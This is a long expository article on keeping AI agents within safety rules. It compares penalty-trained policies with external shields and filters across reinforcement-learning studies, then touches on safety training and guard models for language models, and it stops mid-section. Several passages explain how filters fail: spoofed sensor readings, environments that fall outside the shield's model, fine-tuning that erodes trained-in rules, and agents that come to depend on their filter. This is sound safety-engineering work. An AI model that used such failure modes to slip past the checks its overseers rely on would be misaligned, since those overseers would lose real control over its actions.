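# Trained-in constraints and external filters: which keeps AI agents safe when conditions change

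## Two ways to make an agent keep a rule

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task, such as a program that plays a strategy game, the controller of a drone, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Most agents must also follow some rule while doing the task. The drone must not hit a building, for example, and the language model must not help anyone build a weapon. Developers can train the agent until its own choices follow the rule, or they can leave its choices unchanged and add a separate mechanism that blocks any forbidden action before it takes effect.

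An internalized constraint is a rule that the agent keeps through its own choice of actions, with no outside check. External enforcement uses a separate mechanism to check actions or outputs and block or change the forbidden ones. Either can work well under the conditions its builders had in mind. But agents rarely run under exactly those conditions, and there are reasons to expect the two methods to fail in different situations.

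### Putting the rule into the policy

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. Its policy is the learned rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase total reward.

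A second number, the cost, measures how far the agent breaks the safety rule. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei built simulated robots that had to reach goals without entering hazard zones or knocking over fragile objects. A step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1, and any other step had a cost of 0. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step would be simpler, but Ray and colleagues objected that a designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty gives the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

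They proposed a limit on cost instead. The standard description of an environment in this field is the Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in them, the probabilities of moving from state to state, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs and limits. The problem is then to find the policy π that will

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under the policy, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. Ray and colleagues set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a robot that spends 2.5% of its time in hazard zones satisfies the constraint.

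The limit applies to the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) pointed out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that such a limit treats rare severe violations like frequent mild ones. A robot that behaves perfectly in 39 episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a hazard zone has an average cost of 25, which is within the limit.

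To solve the constrained problem, researchers usually turn it into a penalty problem. The training procedure maximizes

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the price of cost in units of reward. The procedure adjusts λ as it goes along. It improves the policy for a while at the current price, measures the cost, and then changes the price by a step size times the excess over the limit. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.02, the excess is 15 and the change is 0.3, so λ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the next measurement is 20, λ falls by 0.1 to 0.7. The version in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used code library, also keeps λ from dropping below zero, since a negative price would pay the agent for breaking the rule.

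The penalty weight λ affects the policy through the score of each action. In the code that SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* documents, the score is the action's reward advantage minus λ times its cost advantage, apart from a rescaling. (An action's advantage is how far its reward or cost exceeds the policy's average in that situation.) For example, a shortcut across a hazard zone might bring 3 units more reward and 4 units more cost than average. At λ = 0.5 it scores 3 − 2 = +1, and training makes the shortcut more likely. At λ = 0.8 it scores 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, and training makes it less likely. Nothing blocks the shortcut, during training or afterward. λ is no longer used once training ends, but the trained network gives the shortcut a low probability. Penalty training here means training in which breaking the rule lowers the agent's score, so that avoiding violations becomes part of the policy.

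The method roughly works. Across 18 simulated environments, one of Ray and colleagues' penalty-trained agents had 2.6% of the excess cost of an agent trained on reward alone, but it earned only 24% of the reward. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured how close such agents come to the limit. On one navigation task with a limit of 25, a fixed λ and two rules for adjusting it all produced average costs above the limit, at 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8. On another task with the same limit, the fixed λ gave a cost of 4.8, which was far more cautious than the limit required. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same method, and Spoor and colleagues write that these methods "are not strict constraint enforcers by design."

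*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, reports slightly more encouraging results. With the plain adjustment rule, the cost fluctuated around the limit, but a rule that also responds directly to the latest excess met the limits consistently. Spoor and colleagues got their 30.8 with a rule from the same family, so its success probably depends on the task and the tuning. In any case, penalty training gives an agent a tendency whose strength the designer can tune, but it doesn't prove that a particular action will never occur.

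### Putting the rule outside the policy

A filter is an external mechanism that checks each action before it takes effect. Say a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the rule forbids the first. The filter sets that action's probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.4, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. The agent then picks between the two remaining actions.

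This kind of filtering is called action masking, and game-playing agents have long used it to rule out illegal moves. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how it affects learning. A policy network gives each action a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the mask replaces the forbidden action's score with a huge negative number, so the learning signal for the original score is zero. If the agent in the example takes the action that has probability 0.75 and does well, training pushes that action's score up and the other permitted action's score down, but applies no correction to the forbidden one. Because the agent has never tried the forbidden action, it has received no penalty for preferring it, and the preference would remain if someone removed the mask at that point.

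In a game, the rules specify which moves are forbidden. Forbidden actions are harder to identify in a physical system, because an action can be harmless now and make an accident unavoidable later. A shield is a filter that uses a model of the environment to block such actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay in that position for three seconds. The shield blocks any command to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres.

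An algorithm can calculate the number 93, so nobody has to write it by hand. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation as a game between the agent and a worst-case environment. The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, marking every state from which the environment could force an accident whatever the agent did, until it finds no more. The shield then permits only actions that cannot lead into a marked state. An agent that starts outside the marked states therefore stays outside them, during training and afterwards, whatever its policy.

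But the guarantee is, as Könighofer and colleagues say of shields, "always relative to the world model." If a stronger pump filled the tank at 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could hold 102. Alshiekh and colleagues include this condition in their mathematics by defining a game that the shield wins in any state where the real environment has departed from the model, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model.

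When a shield cannot guarantee safety, it can limit the probability of an accident instead. It permits an action if the chance of an accident within a set number of steps is no higher than a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The agent's total risk can still exceed that threshold. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 0.1 over four steps and a risky action that causes an accident one time in ten. The shield permits the risky action at every step because the agent could always be careful from then on. An agent that takes it all four times has a 34% chance of an accident.

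Other filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, an approach often used for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as motor forces. A designer who trains an agent behind any filter has to decide how to score the proposals it overrides. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. If the agent receives the reward for the substitute action, unsafe proposals may well be part of the best policy, since they do no harm. Punishing the agent for unsafe proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the final policy. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

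More recent work on filters makes the same assumption, with good results. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained inside a filter can reach the best performance compatible with safety, as long as it runs with the same filter afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes a policy for competing robots that learns to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that trigger few overrides. Neither result requires the policy to be safe without the filter.

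### The same division in language models

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or, when the model works as an agent, the next command. Safety training, the counterpart of penalty training, changes the model's weights so that the model itself refuses harmful requests or follows stated principles. A guard model, the counterpart of a filter, is a classifier that reads a chatbot's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. Experiments are needed to show how well guard models resist attackers.

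The analogy is useful but incomplete for filters. For a water tank, "never above 100 litres" is a complete specification, and a few lines describe how the water behaves. There is no comparable definition of a harmful answer, and no model of conversation that could be used to derive a shield. Guard models are usually neural networks trained on labelled examples, so although they are external to the agent, they are likely to share some weaknesses with trained policies. The analogy fits safety training better, although developers often combine harmlessness and helpfulness into one score, whereas a constrained problem would keep cost and reward separate.

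### What changes, and what theory predicts

Distribution shift means any difference between the conditions an agent is trained in and those it is used in. Three common kinds are unfamiliar situations, adversarial perturbation, and changed weights.

An unfamiliar situation is one that training did not cover, such as a new map, a new patient or a new kind of request. The expected cost in the constrained problem is an average over the situations the policy meets in training, so the constraint does not limit the cost elsewhere. There the outcome depends on how the network generalizes. According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), when training makes an invalid action less likely in the states an agent visits, it also makes that action less likely in states the agent has not visited, including ones where the action is valid. This happens because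 the network uses the same internal features for many states. Learned avoidance therefore spreads to new situations that resemble the training ones. The agent will probably be too cautious where a harmless situation looks like a dangerous one, and not cautious enough where a new danger looks like nothing in training. Designers can try to reduce both errors by varying the training conditions, as Ray and colleagues did when they rearranged the hazards at the start of every episode.

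A shield's guarantee holds as long as its model covers the new situation, even if the policy behaves erratically. If the model does not cover it, as with the stronger pump, the guarantee no longer holds, and the shield may give no warning.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker chooses in order to cause a violation. Training a policy to keep average violations low gives little protection, because the attacker looks for exceptions, including inputs so rare in training that they hardly affected the average. A filter's vulnerability depends on where it gets its input. If an attacker alters the camera image that the policy uses, a filter with its own sensor still blocks the unsafe action. If the attacker makes the tank's only gauge show 80 litres when the tank holds 98, the shield lets the valve open, because opening it would be safe at 80 litres. *Shields for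 Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The same article reports a simulation in which a delivery drone never crashed when protected by a shield whose designers had assumed that a second drone would actively try to hit it. That protection covers hostile behaviour included in the shield's model, but not false readings.

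Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, changes the model's weights. In theory, this can undo a trained-in rule. In the shortcut example, the score was −0.2 only because of the cost term. If someone continues training on reward alone, λ is in effect zero, the shortcut scores +3, and training brings it back. Ray and colleagues raised a version of this as an open problem, in which an agent moves to a new task under the same safety requirements and may forget how to satisfy them. They suggested experiments but did not run any. The theory does not predict how quickly a rule erodes, or whether it erodes when the new data have nothing to do with safety.

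A filter does not change when the agent's weights do. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield works on a finished policy and that the agent needs no information about it, so in principle one can retrain the agent freely behind it. But if a filter misses some harmful outputs, more will get through when retraining makes the agent produce more of them. For example, if a guard model stops 99 of every 100 harmful outputs and a chatbot produces 10 in a million, one harmful output gets through in every ten million outputs. If fine-tuning raises the chatbot's rate to 10,000 in a million, 1,000 get through in every ten million, even though the guard is the same.

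### Finding out where the safety comes from

When an agent behind a filter never breaks the rule, an observer cannot tell whether the policy has learned the rule or the filter is blocking its violations. Turning the filter off shows which is true. In the basic experiment, researchers train some agents with the filter and others without it, test each group with the filter on and off, and compare the four results.

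| | Run with the filter | Run without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | The arrangement that filter designers recommend | How much of the rule the policy has internalized |
| Trained without the filter | A filter added to a policy that has never met it | The policy alone, with or without penalty training |

The upper right cell is the most informative for this question. Huang and Ontañón call their version of it "masking removed". Given the missing learning signal, we would expect such an agent to keep choosing forbidden actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also warns that an agent may grow dependent on its filter. In the lower left cell, the controller keeps pushing against the limit and the filter keeps pushing back, so the machine jerks between them. The same paper calls this problem chattering.

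A mixed design trains the agent with the filter in place and reduces its reward each time the filter corrects it. In theory, the best policy then never proposes an action that needs correcting, so the filter could be removed without harm. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make this argument but note that a real training run may not reach the best policy.

Experiments that remove a filter after training are harder to interpret because they also expose the agent to unfamiliar situations. An agent trained behind a perfect filter has never been in an unsafe state, so its first mistake puts it in a situation it has no experience of. A count of its violations therefore mixes failures to avoid danger with failures to get out of it.

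The other complication is that an agent can keep its violations low by doing nothing. One of the penalty-trained agents of Ray and colleagues, controlling a four-legged robot, had about 2% of the excess violations of an agent trained on reward alone. Judged only by its violations, it would have seemed a success, but its reward was 0.0 on a scale where the other agent scored 1.

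## A game agent and a drone whose filter is switched off

A filter takes computing time at every step, depends on a model of the environment, and may block useful actions that are only slightly risky. Developers therefore have reasons to train an agent behind a filter and then run it without one. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), "the shield may be discarded" once training has produced an optimal policy, although keeping it is useful when that policy has no safety guarantee. Removing the filter only makes sense if the agent learned the rule during training. In tests by several groups, agents trained behind a filter, with nothing added to teach them the rule, usually didn't learn it.

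Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test, reported in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* ("run time assurance" is an engineering term for a filter). They trained 880 agents, varying the type of filter, the penalties and the learning algorithm, and evaluated each agent with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter "always runs the risk of forming dependence." They worked at this scale because, when they re-ran published comparisons of safe training methods from the original code, they found unequal conditions, such as easier starting positions for the favoured method. Correcting these removed almost all of the reported improvement.

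### Snake without the shield

A smaller study shows in more detail what a shielded agent fails to learn. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Two snakes move through a maze of corridors and choose a direction at each crossing. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting off its opponent. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

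While the snake is still moving towards a crossing, the shield calculates the risk that each exit will lead to a collision. It works out which positions both snakes could reach over the next 15 steps, and weights the opponent's turns by their probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

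Here s is the current state, a is the action, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and m(s′) is the lowest accident probability the agent could achieve from s′ onwards.

Suppose the opponent has a 20% chance of entering the left-hand corridor, where a crash would then be unavoidable, and the corridor is otherwise safe. The risk of turning left is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. A strict shield with a threshold of 0.01 blocks the turn, and a permissive shield with a threshold of 0.5 allows it. If every exit's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows the safest one. The calculation always took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grows exponentially with the horizon.

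Könighofer and colleagues expected a plain shield, like action masking, to teach the agent little about the actions it blocks, so they also tried an "informed shield". This shield gives the agent a reward of −100 for each exit it blocks, the same penalty as for losing a game, even though the snake doesn't take those exits. The agent should then learn which exits are dangerous without having to crash.

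The most demanding test used a risk-taking agent. It earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for any win, including by cutting off the other snake, so it had a reason to get close to its opponent. Könighofer and colleagues trained it in four ways, for 270,000 steps each. Each policy then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
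|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Plain shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies look about equally good. Chance typically moves a count like these by 8 to 15 games, so the differences between 906 and 925 may be due to chance. With the shield off, the policy trained without a shield was clearly the best. The penalties helped, but even training with the better informed shield closed less than half of the gap between training with the plain shield and training with none. The table gives only one figure for each kind of training and doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are less reliable than their direction.

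Wins measure safety only indirectly, however. With the strict shield on, the snake lost only when its opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision, so between 75 and 94 games in every thousand went unwon for reasons unrelated to the safety rule. Without a shield, the unwon games include both collisions and lost races, so the plain-shield policy's 302 unwon games were not all crashes. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions separately, by pausing training every 10,000 steps and playing 1,000 games without a shield. Those counts agree with the win counts for the risk-taking agent, which learned to avoid collisions better when it trained without a shield.

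The result was more mixed for a cautious agent that earned nothing for cutting off its opponent. It had markedly fewer collisions after the strict informed shield was removed, but the permissive informed shield did no better than the plain one. So an agent can learn something from the fines, at least when the task doesn't reward taking risks.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the fines come too early. An unshielded snake loses points when it crashes, but the informed shield fines a turn that might lead to a crash several steps later, which may make it harder for the agent to work out what the danger is. The flat fine may add to the problem. In the example above, the strict shield fines the agent 100 points for the left turn, which has a 20% risk, and the same for a turn into certain death. The agent therefore can't learn from the fines which of two blocked exits is worse.

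They conclude that the shield must stay on when the agent is in use. This doesn't mean that unshielded training teaches the rule well. Even the policy with 870 wins did better with a shield, and the more recent experiments of Pranger and Könighofer are less favourable to unshielded agents. In one of their grid worlds, slippery tiles lie next to lava, and the agent loses a point for falling in. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid, the number of times a patrolling opponent caught the unshielded agent rose steadily. Pranger and Könighofer compared the agents only during training, so their results don't show how the shielded agents would perform without a shield.

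### A drone and the price of a correction

In Snake, the informed shield always imposed the same penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty for being corrected, and its size made a very large difference. Their agent flew a simulated four-rotor drone along a five-second figure-eight course. At each of 250 steps it earned exp(−2d²), where d is its distance in metres from a moving target point, so a perfect flight would score 250. The constraints limited the drone's speed, tilt and position. The position limits were 5% tighter than the course, so following it perfectly would break them, and the agent always had something to gain from a violation.

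Fifty times a second, the predictive filter used a model of the drone, with an allowance for the model's errors, to predict its motion over the next 20 steps (0.4 seconds). It searched for a series of motor commands that started as close as possible to the agent's proposal, satisfied all the constraints, and brought the drone to a region where a simple backup controller could keep it safe from then on. The drone carried out the first command in the series, and the filter repeated the search.

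During training, the agent's reward at each step was

r − α‖u_proposed − u_applied‖²

where r is the tracking reward, the two u terms are the commands before and after filtering, and α sets the price of a correction. Unlike the fine in Snake, this penalty grows with the size of the correction. Suppose that the squared difference between the two commands is 0.05. At α = 0.1 the correction costs 0.005 points, which is almost nothing in a step worth up to 1 point. At α = 10 it costs half a point.

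With the filter on, the policies scored between 202 and 214 at all four values of α, and none of them broke a constraint in the final tests. With the filter removed, the score at α = 0.1 fell from 212.6 to 11.2. A drone that stayed 28 centimetres from its target throughout would score about 214, and one that stayed 1.25 metres away would score about 11, so the policy at α = 0.1 could no longer fly the course at all, and the filter had apparently been controlling much of its flight. At α = 1 the score fell from 214.1 to 31.2. At α = 10 it stayed at 210.7, and at α = 100 it hardly changed from 202.4.

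Every policy broke constraints once the filter was gone, although those with higher values of α did so less often, so the result at α = 10 does not prove that the agent had internalized the rule. The score measures only how well the drone follows its course, and in this task it can do that well while breaking the rule. Removing the filter at α = 10 also increased the spread of scores from 14 to 50. Since no flight can score more than 250, a spread that large around an average of 210.7 means that some flights went badly wrong. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter even when training penalizes corrections.

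Training without the filter didn't solve the problem either. An agent with no safety penalty broke constraints in 82.8% of its training steps. The most effective penalty for violations, 0.1 points per step, reduced this only to 67.0%, and training failed to converge with penalties above 1. These agents also broke constraints in the final tests without a filter. With the filter on during training, agents broke constraints in about 0.22% of steps, because the researchers had softened the constraints slightly so that the filter could always find an answer. A single crash can destroy a real drone, so having fewer violations during training probably matters more than whether the finished policy can do without the filter. The team reported results with the filter on when it flew its policies on a real Crazyflie, a small research quadrotor.

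The opposite change, adding a filter to a policy trained without one, is less dangerous but can reduce performance. The drone policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 222.1 alone and 200.2 with the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* added its filter to policies from four other training methods, in a game where four-legged robots raced to reach each other's touchdown line. The share of games without a safety violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but none of these policies won more than 53.5% of its games with the filter added, compared with 76.5% for policies trained with it. In a version of the game with an attacker and a defender, the filter cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0% and left its safety record almost unchanged. The filter in this study was a trained neural network, so even the policies trained with it broke a safety rule in at least 10% of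 games.

### Fading the shield out

In the Snake and drone tests, the agents stopped learning before they ran without a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), Carr, Junges and colleagues let the agent keep learning while they were removing the shield. Their six tasks were grid puzzles in which the agent sees only part of its situation. In one, it must reach an exit before a faster robot catches it.

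The shield was always on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes. Carr and colleagues then either switched it off completely or applied it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When the probability is 0.9, the agent can take a forbidden action about one time in ten and experience the consequences. The table gives the number of violations, at most one per episode, averaged over the six tasks.

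| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Switching the shield off suddenly halved later violations compared with an agent that never had one, but only after the agent had made 1,867 mistakes. Fading the shield out led to 27 violations in training and produced a policy that broke the rule in about one episode in a thousand. Carr and colleagues argue that an agent relies too heavily on a shield that disappears all at once, whereas a gradual fade lets it experience the penalties for forbidden actions. It probably also helps that the agent already knows a way to the goal by then, so it has less reason to try something dangerous.

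The fade works by allowing some violations, which limits where developers can use it. Carr and colleagues propose it for cases where the shield is too cautious and a violation would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical." In other cases, a developer would have to fade out the shield in a simulator, and the result would depend on how closely the simulator matched the real environment. The six puzzles are also small, and the agents faced the same puzzles in training and testing.

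### The same test in 2026, with several robots

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, removed the filter for practical reasons. A filter for a team of robots has to consider every pair at once and requires information about each robot's next action. With 20 robots, the calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available between commands. A trained policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot, regardless of team size.

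They first confirmed that simply removing the filter after training leads to collisions. Three simulated robots learned to cross an arena with four obstacles using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network estimates the value of actions and another learns to choose the actions rated highly. With the filter off, all the robots still reached their goals, but collisions occurred in 98.3% of episodes.

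Part of the problem is that the filter hides the consequences of a bad proposal. If a robot proposes to drive straight at an obstacle and the filter makes it swerve, the robot gets past safely and the value network credits the proposal to drive straight. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore switched to implicit Q-learning, which learns only from the actions the robots carried out. Collisions fell to 8.0% of episodes. But when the same policy controlled 16 robots, every episode had a collision.

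The remaining problem was that the training data contained almost no near-collisions. To add them without putting any robot at risk, Gadipudi and colleagues generated artificial situations in which robots were close to obstacles or to each other, calculated what the filter would do in each, and trained the policy to do the same, a method called distillation. It eliminated collisions in the three-robot test, even with soft actor-critic, so the missing situations seem to have mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With 16 robots, between 2% and 13% of episodes had a collision, depending on the rest of the training.

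This may also help to explain why the agent learned so little from the penalties in Snake. An informed shield flags a bad turn while the snake is still in a safe position, so the agent doesn't learn what to do after a wrong turn, which it needs to know when the shield is gone. Distillation does teach the agent how to recover.

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how close a robot can get to an obstacle when its policy copies the filter imperfectly. Let h be the robot's distance from the obstacle, minus a safety margin. The filter allows h to shrink at a rate of at most k·h, where k is a constant, so the robot has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. If the policy exceeds the permitted rate by at most ν, then h never falls below −ν/k, however long the robot runs. For example, if k is 2 per second and the policy exceeds the limit by at most 6 centimetres per second, the robot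 enters the margin by no more than 3 centimetres, so a margin of 5 centimetres prevents a collision. The errors don't add up over time because the filter's rule requires a faster retreat the further the robot is inside the margin. At 3 centimetres, the required retreat of 6 centimetres per second cancels the policy's error.

The proof applies to robots whose speed the policy sets directly. For robots with momentum, including the drones in their flight tests, Gadipudi and colleagues relied on measurements. To turn the result into a probability of collision, they also have to assume that the artificial situations cover those the robots will meet in use. The tests with larger teams suggest how safety declines as that assumption weakens. Policies trained with three robots had no collisions in teams of up to eight, but with twenty robots in randomly arranged arenas, they had collisions in 3.3%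 of episodes. In 17 of 18 flights with real Crazyflies, in groups of three and five with no filter at any point, every drone reached its goal without contact.

As an alternative to distillation, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combined a filter with a penalty during training and then ran a humanoid robot safely without the filter. When Gadipudi and colleagues tried that method on their own simulated robots, it led to collisions in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in 23% to 67% of episodes with three robots that had momentum.

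## A robot trained with both a filter and a penalty

The method worked poorly on Gadipudi and colleagues' simulated teams, but it had worked well on a single humanoid robot. Yang and colleagues argue that a filter and a penalty complement each other, because the filter prevents accidents during training and the penalty teaches the policy to propose actions that need no correction. To separate the two effects, they trained policies with both, with either one alone, and with neither.

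### A speed limit that tightens near an obstacle

Their filter follows the same rule as Gadipudi and colleagues' filter, which limits how quickly the safety margin h may shrink. The function that gives h is called a control barrier function. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the boundary, and negative once the robot has broken the rule. In the simplest case, h is the gap between the robot and an obstacle in metres. With α for the constant that the designer chooses, the rule is

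rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

If α is 1 per second, a robot 0.5 metres from an obstacle may approach it at up to 0.5 metres per second, and at 0.1 metres the limit is 0.1 metres per second. A robot that starts 0.5 metres away and always moves at the limit is 0.18 metres away after one second and 0.07 after two, but never reaches the obstacle.

The filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the limit. Let v be the proposed velocity, a the gradient of h (which points in the direction that increases the margin fastest), and b = −αh the lowest permitted rate of change. If a·v is at least b, the proposal passes unchanged. Otherwise the robot moves at

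v_safe = v + (b − a·v)·a / ‖a‖²

Suppose the obstacle is straight ahead, with h = 0.5 and α = 1. Moving forward reduces h, so a = −1, and b = −0.5. A proposed speed of 1.0 gives a·v = −1.0, which is below −0.5. The correction is (−0.5 + 1.0) × (−1) = −0.5, and the robot moves at 0.5. If the policy proposes 0.8 instead, the correction is −0.3 and the robot again moves at 0.5. The filter leaves a proposal of 0.4 unchanged.

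In two dimensions, the filter removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle. A proposed velocity of 1.0 forwards and 0.3 sideways becomes 0.5 forwards and 0.3 sideways. Filters that choose the permitted action nearest to the proposal are called projection filters. Most of them solve an optimization problem at every step, but with a single limit of this kind the formula gives the answer directly, which saves a lot of time when thousands of simulated robots train in parallel.

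The filter doesn't plan a route, so if a policy keeps outputting commands to drive straight at the middle of an obstacle, the robot approaches it more and more slowly and never gets round it.

The rule also assumes that the filter checks the speed continuously, but a simulator moves in steps. If the filter checked only every two seconds, a robot allowed 0.5 metres per second would travel a metre between checks and hit the obstacle. Yang and colleagues prove that the error from checking in steps shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, and they consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough. Their proof covers a moving point whose velocity the policy sets directly, which is much simpler than a walking robot.

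### Different proposals with the same result

In the example, proposals of 0.8 and 1.0 both moved the robot at 0.5. They led to the same next position and the same reward, so the agent could not learn from them that one was further from safe than the other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

Aliasing matters because many algorithms, including soft actor-critic, adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the value estimated by a second network, the critic. Suppose the best speed at this moment is 0.3 because the path is about to bend. The true value then falls as the proposed speed rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and is the same for every proposal above 0.5. A policy that proposes 0.45 learns to slow down, but one that proposes 0.9 may stay there because small changes to its proposal don't affect the value.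 In a demonstration with a simulated drone, Markgraf and colleagues updated such a policy 50 times, and it never reached the safe actions. Even after the filter's correction, its action was not the best safe one.

They compare two ways of fitting a filter into training. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the agent proposes whatever it likes and the critic learns from experience what each proposal leads to. The learning algorithm needs no changes. Alternatively, the filter can be the last layer of the policy, so that every action the policy produces is already safe. Training then has to calculate how a change in the network's weights alters the filtered action, which is a product of three factors:

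(change in value per change in executed speed) × (change in executed speed per change in proposed speed) × (change in proposed speed per change in weights)

When the policy proposes 0.4, the middle factor is 1. When it proposes 0.9, the factor is 0, because the robot moves at 0.5 whether the proposal is 0.9 or 0.91. The product is then zero, however good the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is inside the policy or in the environment. For one family of algorithms, in which the policy chooses actions at random from a learned distribution and the critic rates only states, even the individual updates are identical. The arrangements differ when the policy always gives the same action in the same state. A filter inside the policy then always produces a zero slope. With the filter in the environment, the slope depends on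 a critic that is never perfectly accurate, and the critic's errors can leave a nonzero slope that lets the policy start changing again. In their experiments, training often failed to converge with the filter inside the policy, and training with the filter in the environment did not have this problem.

When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty of w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, as in the previous section's drone experiment. With w = 1, a proposal of 1.0 receives a penalty of 0.25 and a proposal of 0.8 receives 0.09, so the agent can tell them apart. When the filter is inside the policy, a reward penalty can't fix the zero gradient, so designers add the squared distance directly to the quantity that training minimizes. This pulls a proposal of 0.9 down towards 0.5, but the pull disappears at 0.5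 and doesn't reflect later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a separate "penalty critic", which estimates all the future penalties a proposal will lead to and can push the policy further inside the safe region.

They tested the remedies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a drone, running a building's battery and heat pump, and steering a point around obstacles to a goal. The table shows the effect of the reward penalty at the highest weight they tried (w = 2), using a policy without randomness and with the filter in the environment. Scores closer to zero are better.

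| Task | Corrections per episode, no penalty | Corrections per episode, w = 2 | Score, no penalty | Score, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.01 | 0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Drone | 194 | 46 | −49.4 | −42.8 |
| Building energy | 17 | 0 | −16.1 | −20.9 |
| Navigation | 84 | 97 | −34.2 | −48.1 |

The number of corrections is a useful measure of how far an agent has internalized a rule, because it can be taken with the filter on. In an episode without corrections, the agent would have behaved the same way without the filter. By this measure, the pendulum policy had learned the rule without any penalty, and the penalty only made it worse at its task. The energy policy learned the rule from the penalty but performed somewhat worse. The drone policy performed better and needed fewer corrections with the penalty, but it still needed 46 per episode.

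On the navigation task, the heavy penalty lowered the score without reducing the corrections. One of the obstacles always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe route runs close to the limit. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this conflict between the task and the rule. A penalty weight of 0.5 did slightly better than no penalty. The simpler remedy for a filter inside the policy worked much better, cutting the corrections from 82 to 42 at its lowest weight, probably because the policy should end up at the limit itself. However, putting the filter inside the policy took between 3 and 12 times as much computing time.

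### Four ways of training the same robot

Yang and colleagues keep the filter in the environment and add a penalty with two parts:

r_cbf = min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / σ²) − 1

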